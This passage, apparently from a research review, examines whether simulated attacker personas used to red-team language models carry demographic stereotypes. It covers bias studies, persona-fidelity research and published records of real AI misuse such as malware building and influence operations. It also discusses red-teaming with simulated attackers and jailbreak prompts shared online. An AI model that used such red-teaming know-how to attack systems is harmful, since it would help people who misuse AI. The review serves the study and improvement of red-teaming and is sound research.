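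The count of violent continuations is probably somewhat too high. It relied on keywords that included "shot" and "ax", even as parts of longer words, so a continuation about ordering shots of vodka would have counted as violent. That flaw applied to every religion, though, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

OpenAI then trained a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions and produce less toxic text. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the test on it and found little violence and only a weak bias against Muslims. When they replaced the religious labels with common names, both the violence and the bias increased. The model wrote less violence about Muslim celebrities known for peaceful work. This suggests that a detailed life story might weaken a stereotype that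 a name alone would trigger.

A follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023), added human checks of the passages flagged as violent. The bias was many times stronger in ChatGPT than in InstructGPT, mainly because the explicit label "Muslim" had regained much of its effect. The results for names had hardly changed, and the earlier improvement for the label had never really extended to them. Attacker personas usually have names, so the results for names are more relevant to them than those for the original joke.

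Even so, these experiments measure how often a model writes violence when given a Muslim character, whereas a developer simulating attackers specifies the harm and lets the model supply the person. A model can strongly link Muslims to violence and still produce few Muslim attackers. Suppose it makes 66% of its Muslim characters and 15% of its other characters violent, and that 2% of its characters are Muslim when the prompt doesn't specify a religion. Out of 10,000 characters, 132 would be violent Muslims and 1,470 would be violent people of other religions or none. Muslims would make up 8% of the violent characters, which is four times their share of all characters but still a small minority.

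In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 70B to write debates in seven languages. In the debates about terrorism, one speaker favoured peace and the other argued that peace efforts undermined cultural values and long struggles. The model had to assign each role to one of five groups: Arabs, Africans, Indians, South Asians or Westerners. Saeed and colleagues report that the models cast Arabs as the speaker against peace efforts at least 89% of the time.

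That figure shows that the association was easy to draw out of models from 2024, but it doesn't show how often they would have invented an Arab extremist without such a prompt. The prompt called the second speaker's side the "stereotyped group" and required the model to choose one, so the model could have chosen Arabs because they fit a known stereotype. The speaker is also an expert with a hard-line opinion, not a terrorist.

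### Suspects in emergency calls

Other evidence comes from models that judge a suspect someone else has described, a task more like that of PersonaTeaming's judge than its generator. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. The models rated on a five-level scale how urgently the police should respond. The tests of race compared two versions of a call that were identical except that in one the caller described the suspect as a Black man.

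In three of the five race scenarios, the description made no overall difference. It raised the urgency of an English call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar by 0.12 of a level. But when an English-speaking caller reported that a man had followed them home at night, the description lowered the urgency by an average of 0.22 of a level, and seven of the 11 models rated the call less urgent. The effect in Mandarin was half as large and could have been due to chance.

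Muslim names or clothing had opposite effects in different scenes. They raised the urgency when a man left a bag in a subway station, in nine of the 11 models in English. They lowered it when a man with a backpack stood near a monument, mostly because of very large drops from Claude and DeepSeek. A fixed belief that Muslims are dangerous would have raised the urgency in both scenes.

Almost all of the differences came from ambiguous calls. When the caller described a stabbing or a hostage situation in progress, the models chose nearly the same level whoever the suspect was. The average absolute difference was 0.015 of a level for clear violence and 0.207 for everything else.

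The race test can't separate the effect of race from the effect of giving any description, because the comparison call gave no racial description and no version described a white man. A model might lower the urgency slightly for any description, perhaps because a caller who got a clear look at the suspect sounds less frightened. The statistical tests probably also overstate the certainty of the results. Each model rated each version of a call 30 times, but the settings removed nearly all randomness and the opening and closing words had only ten variations, so many of the 30 ratings were close to repeats.

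### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for these results is that models inherit stereotypes from the text they learn from. This fits GPT-2 and GPT-3 well, since OpenAI had not yet trained either of them to avoid such output. It also fits the finding in *StereoTales* that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which came from ten companies. These companies presumably train on much of the same web text, but they also use similar safety training methods, so shared associations don't prove that the text is responsible.

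Training data can't easily explain the skew in Gemini's crime stories, because it is hard to imagine a large body of writing in which 96% of robbers are women. Mirza and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce bias made the models overcorrect, which assumes that arrests are a fair standard.

If they are right, the reversals should appear mainly where developers have concentrated safety training, and there is some sign of this. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to judge how harmful stereotypes are. Compared with the British panel, the models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful and those about religion, immigration, income and education as less harmful. A model that rates harm this way might well invent a female robber and an Arab extremist. Guey and colleagues likewise suggest that developers have worked harder on race than on religious dress, which could be why race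 had the smallest effect in their audit. Alternatively, they suggest, a turban or a Muslim name has narrower associations in the training text than the words "Black man".

None of these studies tested the same crime prompt on one model before and after safety training, which would be needed to show overcorrection. The closest comparison is between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, where training weakened the link between Muslims and violence without reversing it. Mirza and colleagues tested only finished models, with a prompt that included a reminder about fairness. Overcorrection is a reasonable guess for gender in the models of 2024, but little more than a guess for newer models.

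Implicit-association tests, in which a model sorts words between two groups, are inconclusive on this question. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, ran them on more than 50 models, with categories that included guilt and weapons, and found that newer models were not reliably less biased. Their scoring lets biases in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that overcorrected on half of the tests could look neutral.

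The third possibility is that models avoid the subject. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories from each of 236 countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which somebody in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. Real conflicts appeared only in softened form. They point out that the subjects models learn to refuse, such as extremism and harassment, are central to many novels.

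This is suggestive, but none of their prompts asked for a crime, so the model never had to portray an offender. They also base their description of its training on an OpenAI document about a different family of models. When Mirza and colleagues asked for offenders directly, they got all 2,400 stories, so outright avoidance can't explain the crime results. A milder form might, if a model that has to write about a murderer makes the murderer as sympathetic as possible.

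Avoidance could matter more for simulated attackers than for stories, because models are much more likely to refuse a request for an attack. These refusals would cause a skew if they depended on the attacker's identity. Rettberg and Wigers cite earlier work in which Gemini refused to write stories about Black people. If a model will write a white extremist but not a Muslim one, Muslim extremists will be missing from the set, and a developer who saves only completed personas will have no record of the refusals.

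## How faithfully models simulate people, and why attackers are harder

A developer could simulate 1,000 attackers with the right mix of ages, countries and motives and still get poor attacks, because the model may write all of them in the same polite, educated style. *Persona fidelity* is how closely a simulated person or population matches the real one in answers, behaviour and variety. Researchers have measured it for voters, shoppers and survey respondents, but attackers are harder to check and probably harder to simulate.

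### What counts as a match

A simulation can match real people at four levels. It can get a group's average right, the spread of answers within the group, or the relations between attributes, such as whether skilled attackers are also patient. The fourth and hardest level is predicting what a particular person would say. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another.

Suppose real attackers are spread evenly across five levels of technical skill, but a model mostly produces attackers of moderate skill.

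| Skill level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attackers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Simulated attackers | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The average level is 3 in both rows, but the simulation contains no complete beginners and no experts, so checking only the average would miss the difference.

The *variance ratio* detects this. It is the variance of the simulated population divided by the variance of the real one, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 0.2 ÷ 2, or 0.1, and a ratio of 1 would mean the right amount of spread. *Total variation distance* (TVD) compares the share of people in every category:

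TVD = ½ × Σ |real share − simulated share|

The gaps in the table are 20, 10, 60, 10 and 20 percentage points. They add up to 120, and the distance is half of that, 60% or 0.6. This means 60% of the simulated attackers would have to move to another level for the two rows to match.

Both measures can miss errors. The variance ratio can be 1 even when the average is badly wrong. Total variation distance is the same whether a simulation turns an expert into a beginner or into someone slightly less expert. (The Wasserstein distance, which several of the studies below use, fixes this by measuring how far the answers would have to move to match the real ones.) Both measures also cover only one attribute at a time. If half of real attackers are experts and half want money, a simulation could match both shares and still be wrong about how many of the experts want money.

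*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found failures like the one in the table when it compared models with people in operations management experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order. In some of the experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's. The models repeatedly gave the same few values, while people's answers covered a wide range.

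### The case for simulated people

Argyle, Busby and colleagues made an influential case for simulated survey respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argued that a model's demographic biases can be useful, because a model that has learned which opinions go with which groups can give a group's opinions when a prompt describes one of its members. On this view, the associations that produce a stereotyped attacker could also produce a realistic one if the model gets their strength right.

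There is some support for this. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of human survey and experimental data, with participants from more than 130 countries, and asked 45 models to predict how the answers would divide. They scored each model against an even guess, which gives every answer the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − TVD between model and people ÷ TVD between even guess and people)

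A perfect prediction scores 100 and the even guess scores 0. Hu and colleagues divide by an average for the whole dataset, because in cases like the skill example the even guess is exactly right and the calculation would mean dividing by zero. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Larger models did better, which suggests that newer ones would score higher. But the models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices, such as those in a moral dilemma or a gamble. They may therefore be less reliable for simulating attackers, whose actions matter much more than their opinions.

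*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why earlier simulations looked so good. Those studies mostly compared population averages, often used multiple-choice questions, and often asked about topics on which identity groups differ little. Wang and colleagues instead collected open-ended answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 American identities, on topics where identity was likely to matter.

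### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang and colleagues also asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member of the group would. They had four models from 2023 answer in the same roles and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, models playing a person with impaired vision were closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and gave a view on immigration, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

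Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and trace it to the training text. People rarely state their identity in what they write online, and when a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it.

*Flattening* is the loss of variety within a group when a model simulates its members. On nearly every measure, all four models showed it. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't solve this, because GPT-4's text turned into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

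Flattening has two proposed explanations, and both may be true. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the basic training objective, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text, while Hu and colleagues attribute it to later training. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on the questions that divided people most. Part of this pattern could come from the method, since the raw models' predictions came from word probabilities while the tuned models had to state percentages.

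The difference matters to a developer who hopes to get varied attackers by using a model without safeguards. Wang and colleagues tested four models, including an "uncensored" one whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, and its answers were also flat.

### What models add to a persona

Models also exaggerate racial and ethnic identity. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 126 Americans' descriptions of themselves, their values and an average day with 1,512 personas that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 wrote in answer to the same questions. Whatever their race, the people's most distinctive words were ordinary ones like "people", "work" and "try". The models' most distinctive words included "heritage" for most of the minority groups, "resilience" for Black personas and "abuela" for Hispanic ones. This continued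 even when the prompt also gave the persona's job, age, nationality and relationship status.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Each prompt told the model its race, which may have led it to treat race as relevant, whereas nobody told the participants to write as members of a race. But developers who use attacker personas also specify identity in their prompts. A real fraudster who wants help with a fake invoice has no reason to mention his heritage, but a simulated one might. Attack prompts would then contain more identity cues than real attackers' prompts do, which would strengthen the link between persona and prompt. Without that link, skew in the personas can't reach the target model.

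Models assign demographics to people even when nobody asks them to play a particular group. Amidei and colleagues had models imagine people from questionnaire answers alone, and the answers contained no demographics. GPT-4o had generated those answers while playing students with an average age of about 19, of whom 79% were women. Of the people GPT-4o then imagined from the answers, 26% were women and 99% were white. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, made every person a straight white man.

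When these invented people retook the personality questionnaire, their average scores were still close to the original ones. With psychoticism set to its maximum, the characters from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8 and 5.5 out of 6 on that trait. The models had made most of these characters non-binary, but a developer who checked only for the intended personality would have approved both sets.

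In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fuller descriptions help, using about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas had only age, sex, race and state, sampled from American census data. In the second version, a model added income, education and occupation from fixed categories. The third added politics and leisure interests in the model's own words, and in the fourth the model wrote a free description. Models then voted as these people in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

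The bare census personas came closest to the real election results. The more of a persona's description a model had written, the further left the vote moved. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the fully described personas gave every state to the Democrats in 2024. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably read about those results. Personas with free descriptions were also more likely to choose a greener car and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, though there was no survey of real people's choices for comparison.

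The damage came from having a model write the details. An equally long biography based on an interview with a real person may well improve a simulation. But a model usually writes the biographies of simulated attackers, and in this experiment model-written descriptions also became more cheerful as they got longer. A long model-written backstory may therefore make an attacker nicer as well as closer to the sort of person the model usually writes, which is another reason to fix a persona's attributes in advance.

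### Whose behaviour the default user resembles

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. But in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete online shopping tasks, such as changing an order, with the help of a GPT-4o assistant. They compared how often the assistant succeeded with these people and with simulated users. The calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates over six levels of task difficulty.

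| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Success rate with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who speak Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenyans | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigerians | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Indians | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated users represented white speakers of Standard American English best, and Indians and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English worst. The gap between the two American dialects was as large as any gap between countries. With about 40 people in each group, though, the differences in success rates between countries could easily be due to chance.

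The measured errors are probably too high for every group. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often simulated users had succeeded in five attempts, so some tasks fell into the lowest category by chance and would have gone better on another try with any user. This shouldn't affect the comparison between groups. More importantly, the researchers removed identity cues from the instructions, so no model was told to play a Kenyan, for example. The experiment shows whom a model resembles when nobody specifies a persona, as when a developer asks only for "a malicious user".

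When a prompt does specify a group, other problems appear. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped and the least varied. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. An attack set that uses Hispanic personas could unintentionally contain Spanish mainly in its harmful prompts.

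### Prompts that improve the match

Lutz and colleagues also compared nine ways of giving a model its role. Models used less stereotyped wording when the prompt implied the identity with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", instead of stating it, and when it presented the identity as an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about gender and race. Language switching almost disappeared with names. The interview format also brought survey answers closer to those of real groups. For the best model, it reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

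Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random on the survey. Llama identified the most popular answer but put nearly all its probability on it, an extreme case of flattening. No wording of the prompt fixed this.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that names such as Darnell Pierre usually made the portrayal of Black Americans more like their own accounts, though names did less for white Americans. Hemmatian and Varshney, however, found that common names brought out more anti-Muslim bias than the label "Muslim" did. The first study measured resemblance to a group's own words, while the second measured violent content, which is arguably the closer comparison for attackers. Names can also evoke the wrong background. Lutz and colleagues chose Jeanbaptiste as a Black American surname, but one model described a person with that name as a history enthusiast from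 Paris.

Demographic labels may be unnecessary if the only aim is to make attacks more varied. Wang and colleagues gave models different kinds of persona and had them respond to open-ended scenarios. Random personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, generally produced the widest range of answers. Myers-Briggs types and star signs also produced varied answers.

### Simulated users who take security too seriously

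Fidelity research has come closest to red-teaming by testing how well models simulate ordinary people's approach to security. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tests built from 15 published studies of real people. The tests cover attitudes, behaviour and the relations between traits, such as whether worried people see more risk. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

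The behaviour scores are hard to interpret. Each test compares how often people do something under two conditions, and a simulation in which the condition makes no difference scores 50. If 70% of simulated people disclose a secret on a casual website and 50% on a formal one, the simulation scores only 54, even if real people behave exactly that way. The average behaviour score of 56 could therefore reflect weak simulations or good simulations of small effects.

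Individual tests are more revealing. In one, a website asks for personal information, and real people disclose more if the site links to a privacy policy. When the personas included a general attitude to privacy, at least 99 of 100 gave false information with or without the link, applying the same distrust to every situation. With personas written for this scenario, the number fell to 21 when the link was present, reproducing the effect seen in real people.

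But the same scenario-specific personas showed too little variation in attitudes. When asked whether they shred personal documents, 754 of 759 gave the highest possible answer, and only one mentioned not owning a shredder. With the more general personas, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned a practical obstacle of that kind. Writing personas in a way that improves behaviour can therefore remove most of the variation in attitudes.

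Using better models didn't solve this. GPT-4.1 came last, ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and additional reasoning made GPT-5 slightly worse. *SimBench* found the opposite trend, with larger models doing better. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that security decisions are a special case because people make them carelessly while trying to do something else, and a capable model reasons too well to imitate that.

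They caution that adversarial testing assumes simulated people have realistic attitudes and behaviour. Their own agents often followed security rules too strictly or behaved in idealised ways. They think simulations are still good enough for suggesting possible failures, because a suggestion only has to be plausible. Plausibility is not enough for estimating how often something happens. By the same reasoning, an unrealistic attacker can still find a real weakness in a target model, but a thousand of them are a poor guide to what real attackers will do, and perhaps a poor training set.

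The people in these tests were potential victims, not attackers. It is a reasonable guess that a model that can't simulate a careless customer will also have trouble simulating a careless criminal.

### No survey of attackers

All of these scores require real people's answers for comparison. Nobody can draw a random sample of people who want help with fraud, because they have good reason not to come forward, and the ones who get caught may differ from the ones who don't. A developer can therefore measure how varied a set of simulated attackers is, but can't check whether that matches the variety among real attackers.

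The nearest substitute is a survey of ordinary people about unpleasant traits. *SimBench* includes questionnaires on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, and on belief in conspiracy theories. Even the best models predicted the answers very poorly, often worse than if they had assumed that people chose each option equally often. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models worse at representing views that it discourages. However, the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find various jokes, which safety training is less likely to affect. GPT-4.1 also predicted answers to a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism very well, so the problem doesn't extend to every unwelcome opinion.

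### Reluctant villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models play bad people. It took 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had leading models of 2025 continue a scene in character. Another model scored the responses, deducting points for anything that didn't fit the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

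Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so models seem to have trouble portraying selfishness even without malice. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match with insults and shoving, while the Chinese model GLM-4.6 kept the characters calculating. Yi and colleagues conclude that models replace manipulation with open aggression because safety training discourages deceit more than rudeness.

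If simulated attackers behave like this, they will be easy to recognise. A target model trained on them may learn to refuse threats and insults but learn little about a patient con artist whose requests look like ordinary work.

The evidence that safety training causes the drop is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. Yi and colleagues didn't compare any model with a version of itself that lacked safety training. They point out that the Claude models, known for strict training, ranked low on villains despite ranking high as chatbots. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked even lower on villains. The penalties for individual traits don't fit the theory neatly either, since heroes described as loyal lost as many points on average as egoists described as manipulative. The drop is also modest, since the scoring formula deducts half a point for one additional minor slip. The judge was itself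 a language model, so the scores also reflect its biases about how a villain talks.

Large developers can avoid some of this, as Anthropic does when it uses a version of its model without safeguards to play a cyberattacker. Outside researchers usually have to use commercial models with the safeguards in place, as PersonaTeaming did with GPT-4o. Safety training presumably affects their simulated attackers most.

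### Too polite and too well informed

Simulated users without bad intentions err in the opposite direction, by being too polite and cooperative. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of real customers'. The simulated customers volunteered everything the assistant needed and never became properly frustrated. As a result, assistants succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with them, but only 63.6% of the time with people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the same excessive politeness, which it calls a "Utopian Tendency", and finds it especially misleading in disputes after a sale.

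The same model can exaggerate both politeness and villainy. Its characters seem to be courteous by default and theatrical when they are meant to be bad, with little in between, whereas many real people who misuse a chatbot are probably just impatient. Some real attackers are polite on purpose, so courtesy alone doesn't make a simulation wrong. The problem is that nearly all simulated attackers would be courteous.

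How a user reacts to resistance matters even more when simulating attackers, because the target model will often refuse. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) took real chatbot conversations and had models write the user's next message. It compared messages written after the assistant challenged the user's stated opinion with those written after the assistant endorsed it. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour between the two cases much less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead of arguing. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real users, so current models don't all have this limitation to the same degree.

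The GPT simulator also used knowledge that the user it was playing shouldn't have had. Whether it argued depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Showing it examples from real users didn't help, but a prompt that limited what the user was supposed to know did. The same fault would make a simulated attacker with little skill unrealistic, because the model would use its own knowledge to choose the right next question. An instruction limiting the attacker's knowledge would be easy to try.

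### Attackers in the words of others

Wang and colleagues' argument about identity groups probably applies even more strongly to attackers. Few people publish under the label "fraudster" or "extremist recruiter". Most of the text that uses those words comes from journalists, novelists, prosecutors and companies that sell security training. A model trained on this text will learn how outsiders picture an attacker, and news and fiction both favour dramatic or unusual cases. The shouting villains that Yi and colleagues observed are what one would expect from such training text, although those characters were themselves taken from novels.

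This is an inference, and one objection is that the web also contains attackers' own words, such as scam emails that recipients have posted as warnings and jailbreak prompts that their authors have shared. But these texts rarely describe the person who wrote them, so a model could learn from them what an attack looks like and still get its picture of the attacker from the news.

Wang and colleagues' design could test this idea. A researcher would need real scam messages, along with messages from ordinary people and a model who were each asked to write like a scammer. If the model's messages resembled the ordinary people's more than the real ones, the simulated scammer would be an outsider's impression. The test needs only scammers' messages, so no one would have to survey the scammers themselves.

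## Which standard to judge skew against: records of real misuse and the alternatives

Whether a set of simulated attackers is skewed depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 simulated attackers come from one country, which accounts for 40% of known misuse and 10% of the product's users. The set has 100 too few attackers from that country if it should match known misuse, 200 too many if it should match the product's users, and 100 too many if it should have equal numbers from five countries.

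A developer could reasonably use any of these standards, or could ignore who the attackers are and check whether the set covers the most serious harms. Records of real misuse are the obvious place to start because they are the closest thing to a survey of attackers.

### What the companies' records contain

AI companies publish reports on the accounts they ban. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to a public catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person or group appears, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted.

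Technical skill is part of that score, so Guru and colleagues removed it and measured its correlation with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. A developer who makes every simulated hacker an expert therefore probably leaves out many of the people who matter. The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because the analysis covers only accounts that left enough detail to classify. If that excluded many of the least skilled, the narrower range of skill would weaken the correlation.

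The records can also help decide what simulated attackers should do. Four in five of these accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, so a chat-only test would leave out the way most of them worked. About 69% asked for help building tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used the model to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual cases instead. The actors include suspected state espionage groups, criminals, spyware vendors and people working alone. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, and a person in Bangladesh mass-produced fake news. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

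OpenAI's reports give a likely country of origin for most cases. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), four of the ten cases probably came from China. The mix in later reports is quite different. The table also includes OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

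| Report | Cases | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | Four from China; others from Cambodia and the Philippines or with possible links to Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| February 2026 | 7 | Two from China, two from Russia, two from Cambodia, one spread over Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and other countries |
| June 2026 | 2 | Both from China |
| October 2026 | 2 | One from Russia, one from Iran |

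China's share goes from 40% to 29%, then to 100%, then to zero, but these swings are weak evidence of any change in who misuses ChatGPT. The June 2026 report had a single theme, covert campaigns about American technology policy, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories of impact. In August, between the last two reports in the table, OpenAI also banned a group of Russian users who had hidden behind VPNs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

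The mix also depends on the type of harm. The fraud networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Of Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A developer who wanted to match the records would need a separate mix for each type of harm, and some of those mixes would be based on about six cases.

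The records are almost no help in judging demographic skew. The companies describe what people did, which language they wrote in and whom they seemed to work for, but don't break users down by age, sex, ethnicity or religion. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, likewise sorts misuse by activity. Personal details appear mostly by accident, as when a worker in a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. If 80% of a developer's simulated fraudsters are men, the developer can't tell from these reports whether that share is too high.

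### Why a list of banned accounts is not a census

If 100 people in each of two countries misuse a model in the same way, and the company catches 30 in the first and 10 in the second, the first country supplies 75% of the company's record of misuse although it has only half of the offenders. FBI arrest figures have the same weakness when used to judge skew in crime stories, because they also count only people who were caught.

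Companies catch more people in some places than in others for several reasons, one of which is that they act on tips. A group that investigates the Wagner mercenary network led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI led it to a Kenyan one. OpenAI's investigation of a Russian campaign in Africa began with a lead from Meta. Operations that journalists and other companies already watch are therefore more likely to end up in the records of misuse.

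Investigators also search where they expect to find misuse. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search limited to adversaries would miss any worrying project in a friendly country.

Access rules add another distortion. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so anyone there who uses Claude or ChatGPT is already breaking the rules and usually has to disguise their location. In May 2026, Anthropic banned venom and toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. Their work had largely therapeutic aims, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Anthropic would have had one less reason to ban a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country.

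Even one company's record of misuse can change as its detectors improve. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts in their data with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Detection and publication probably select for opposite kinds of people. Users who state a harmful purpose are easy to catch, and Anthropic notes, in discussing biology, that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Anthropic then publishes the most novel cases. Ordinary misuse by moderately careful people could be missed at both stages.

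Attribution is uncertain too. OpenAI could not determine the locations or nationalities of the people behind a set of fraudulent job applications, although their methods resembled North Korean schemes. It placed another group in mainland China partly because its members wrote in Simplified Chinese and worked mainland business hours. That inference is reasonable, but it makes the record partly circular as evidence of how often attackers from China write in Chinese. Some participants may not be attackers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation employed researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

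Accounts do not correspond one-to-one with people. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, while one account run by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Many people who misuse AI never appear in these records because they use models that no provider monitors. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies open models whose safeguards people have removed, and cites earlier research on 212 real cases of malicious services built on language models. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

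The public record is also small. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* counts just over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. So few cases can show that a kind of attacker exists, which is enough reason to include an undergraduate spy in a test, but not what proportion of spies are undergraduates.

### Matching people who misuse AI

The best argument for using real misuse as the standard is that testing time is limited, and a developer should spend it on the methods, products and skill levels found in real attacks. The records support this standard best for methods, which investigators observe directly, and worst for identity.

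Even a complete and accurate record of attackers would mislead a developer who copied its demographics into training data. In an invented example, a service has a million users, 100,000 of them in group A. One hundred users misuse the service, and 40 of those are in group A. The group makes up 40% of the attackers, although only 0.04% of its members are attackers.

Now the developer builds a training set of 1,000 harmful prompts that match the attackers and 1,000 harmless prompts that match the users, with each person's group visible in the prompt. Group A supplies 400 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the harmless ones, so 80% of its prompts are harmful, compared with 40% for everyone else. The training set preserves the relative odds of misuse, which are six times as high for A as for everyone else in the real population too. But it makes harmless members of A look like exceptions, when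 nearly all real members are harmless.

Even if a sixfold difference is real information, it would raise the chance of harm from an ambiguous request only slightly, and that chance would still be near zero. A model that acted on the difference would disadvantage tens of thousands of innocent people.

### Matching all users

A developer could instead give the simulated attackers the same mix of countries, languages and ages as the product's users. If the harmless prompts have the same mix, identity cues no longer predict harm. The developer also has much better data on its users than on its real attackers, at least for language and apparent country.

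This standard makes problems in small groups hard to detect. A language that 1% of users speak would get ten attackers out of 1,000. If the true attack success rate in that language were 20%, a test with ten attempts could easily give a measured rate anywhere from 0% to 40%. With 100 attempts, the measured rate would usually fall between 12% and 28%.

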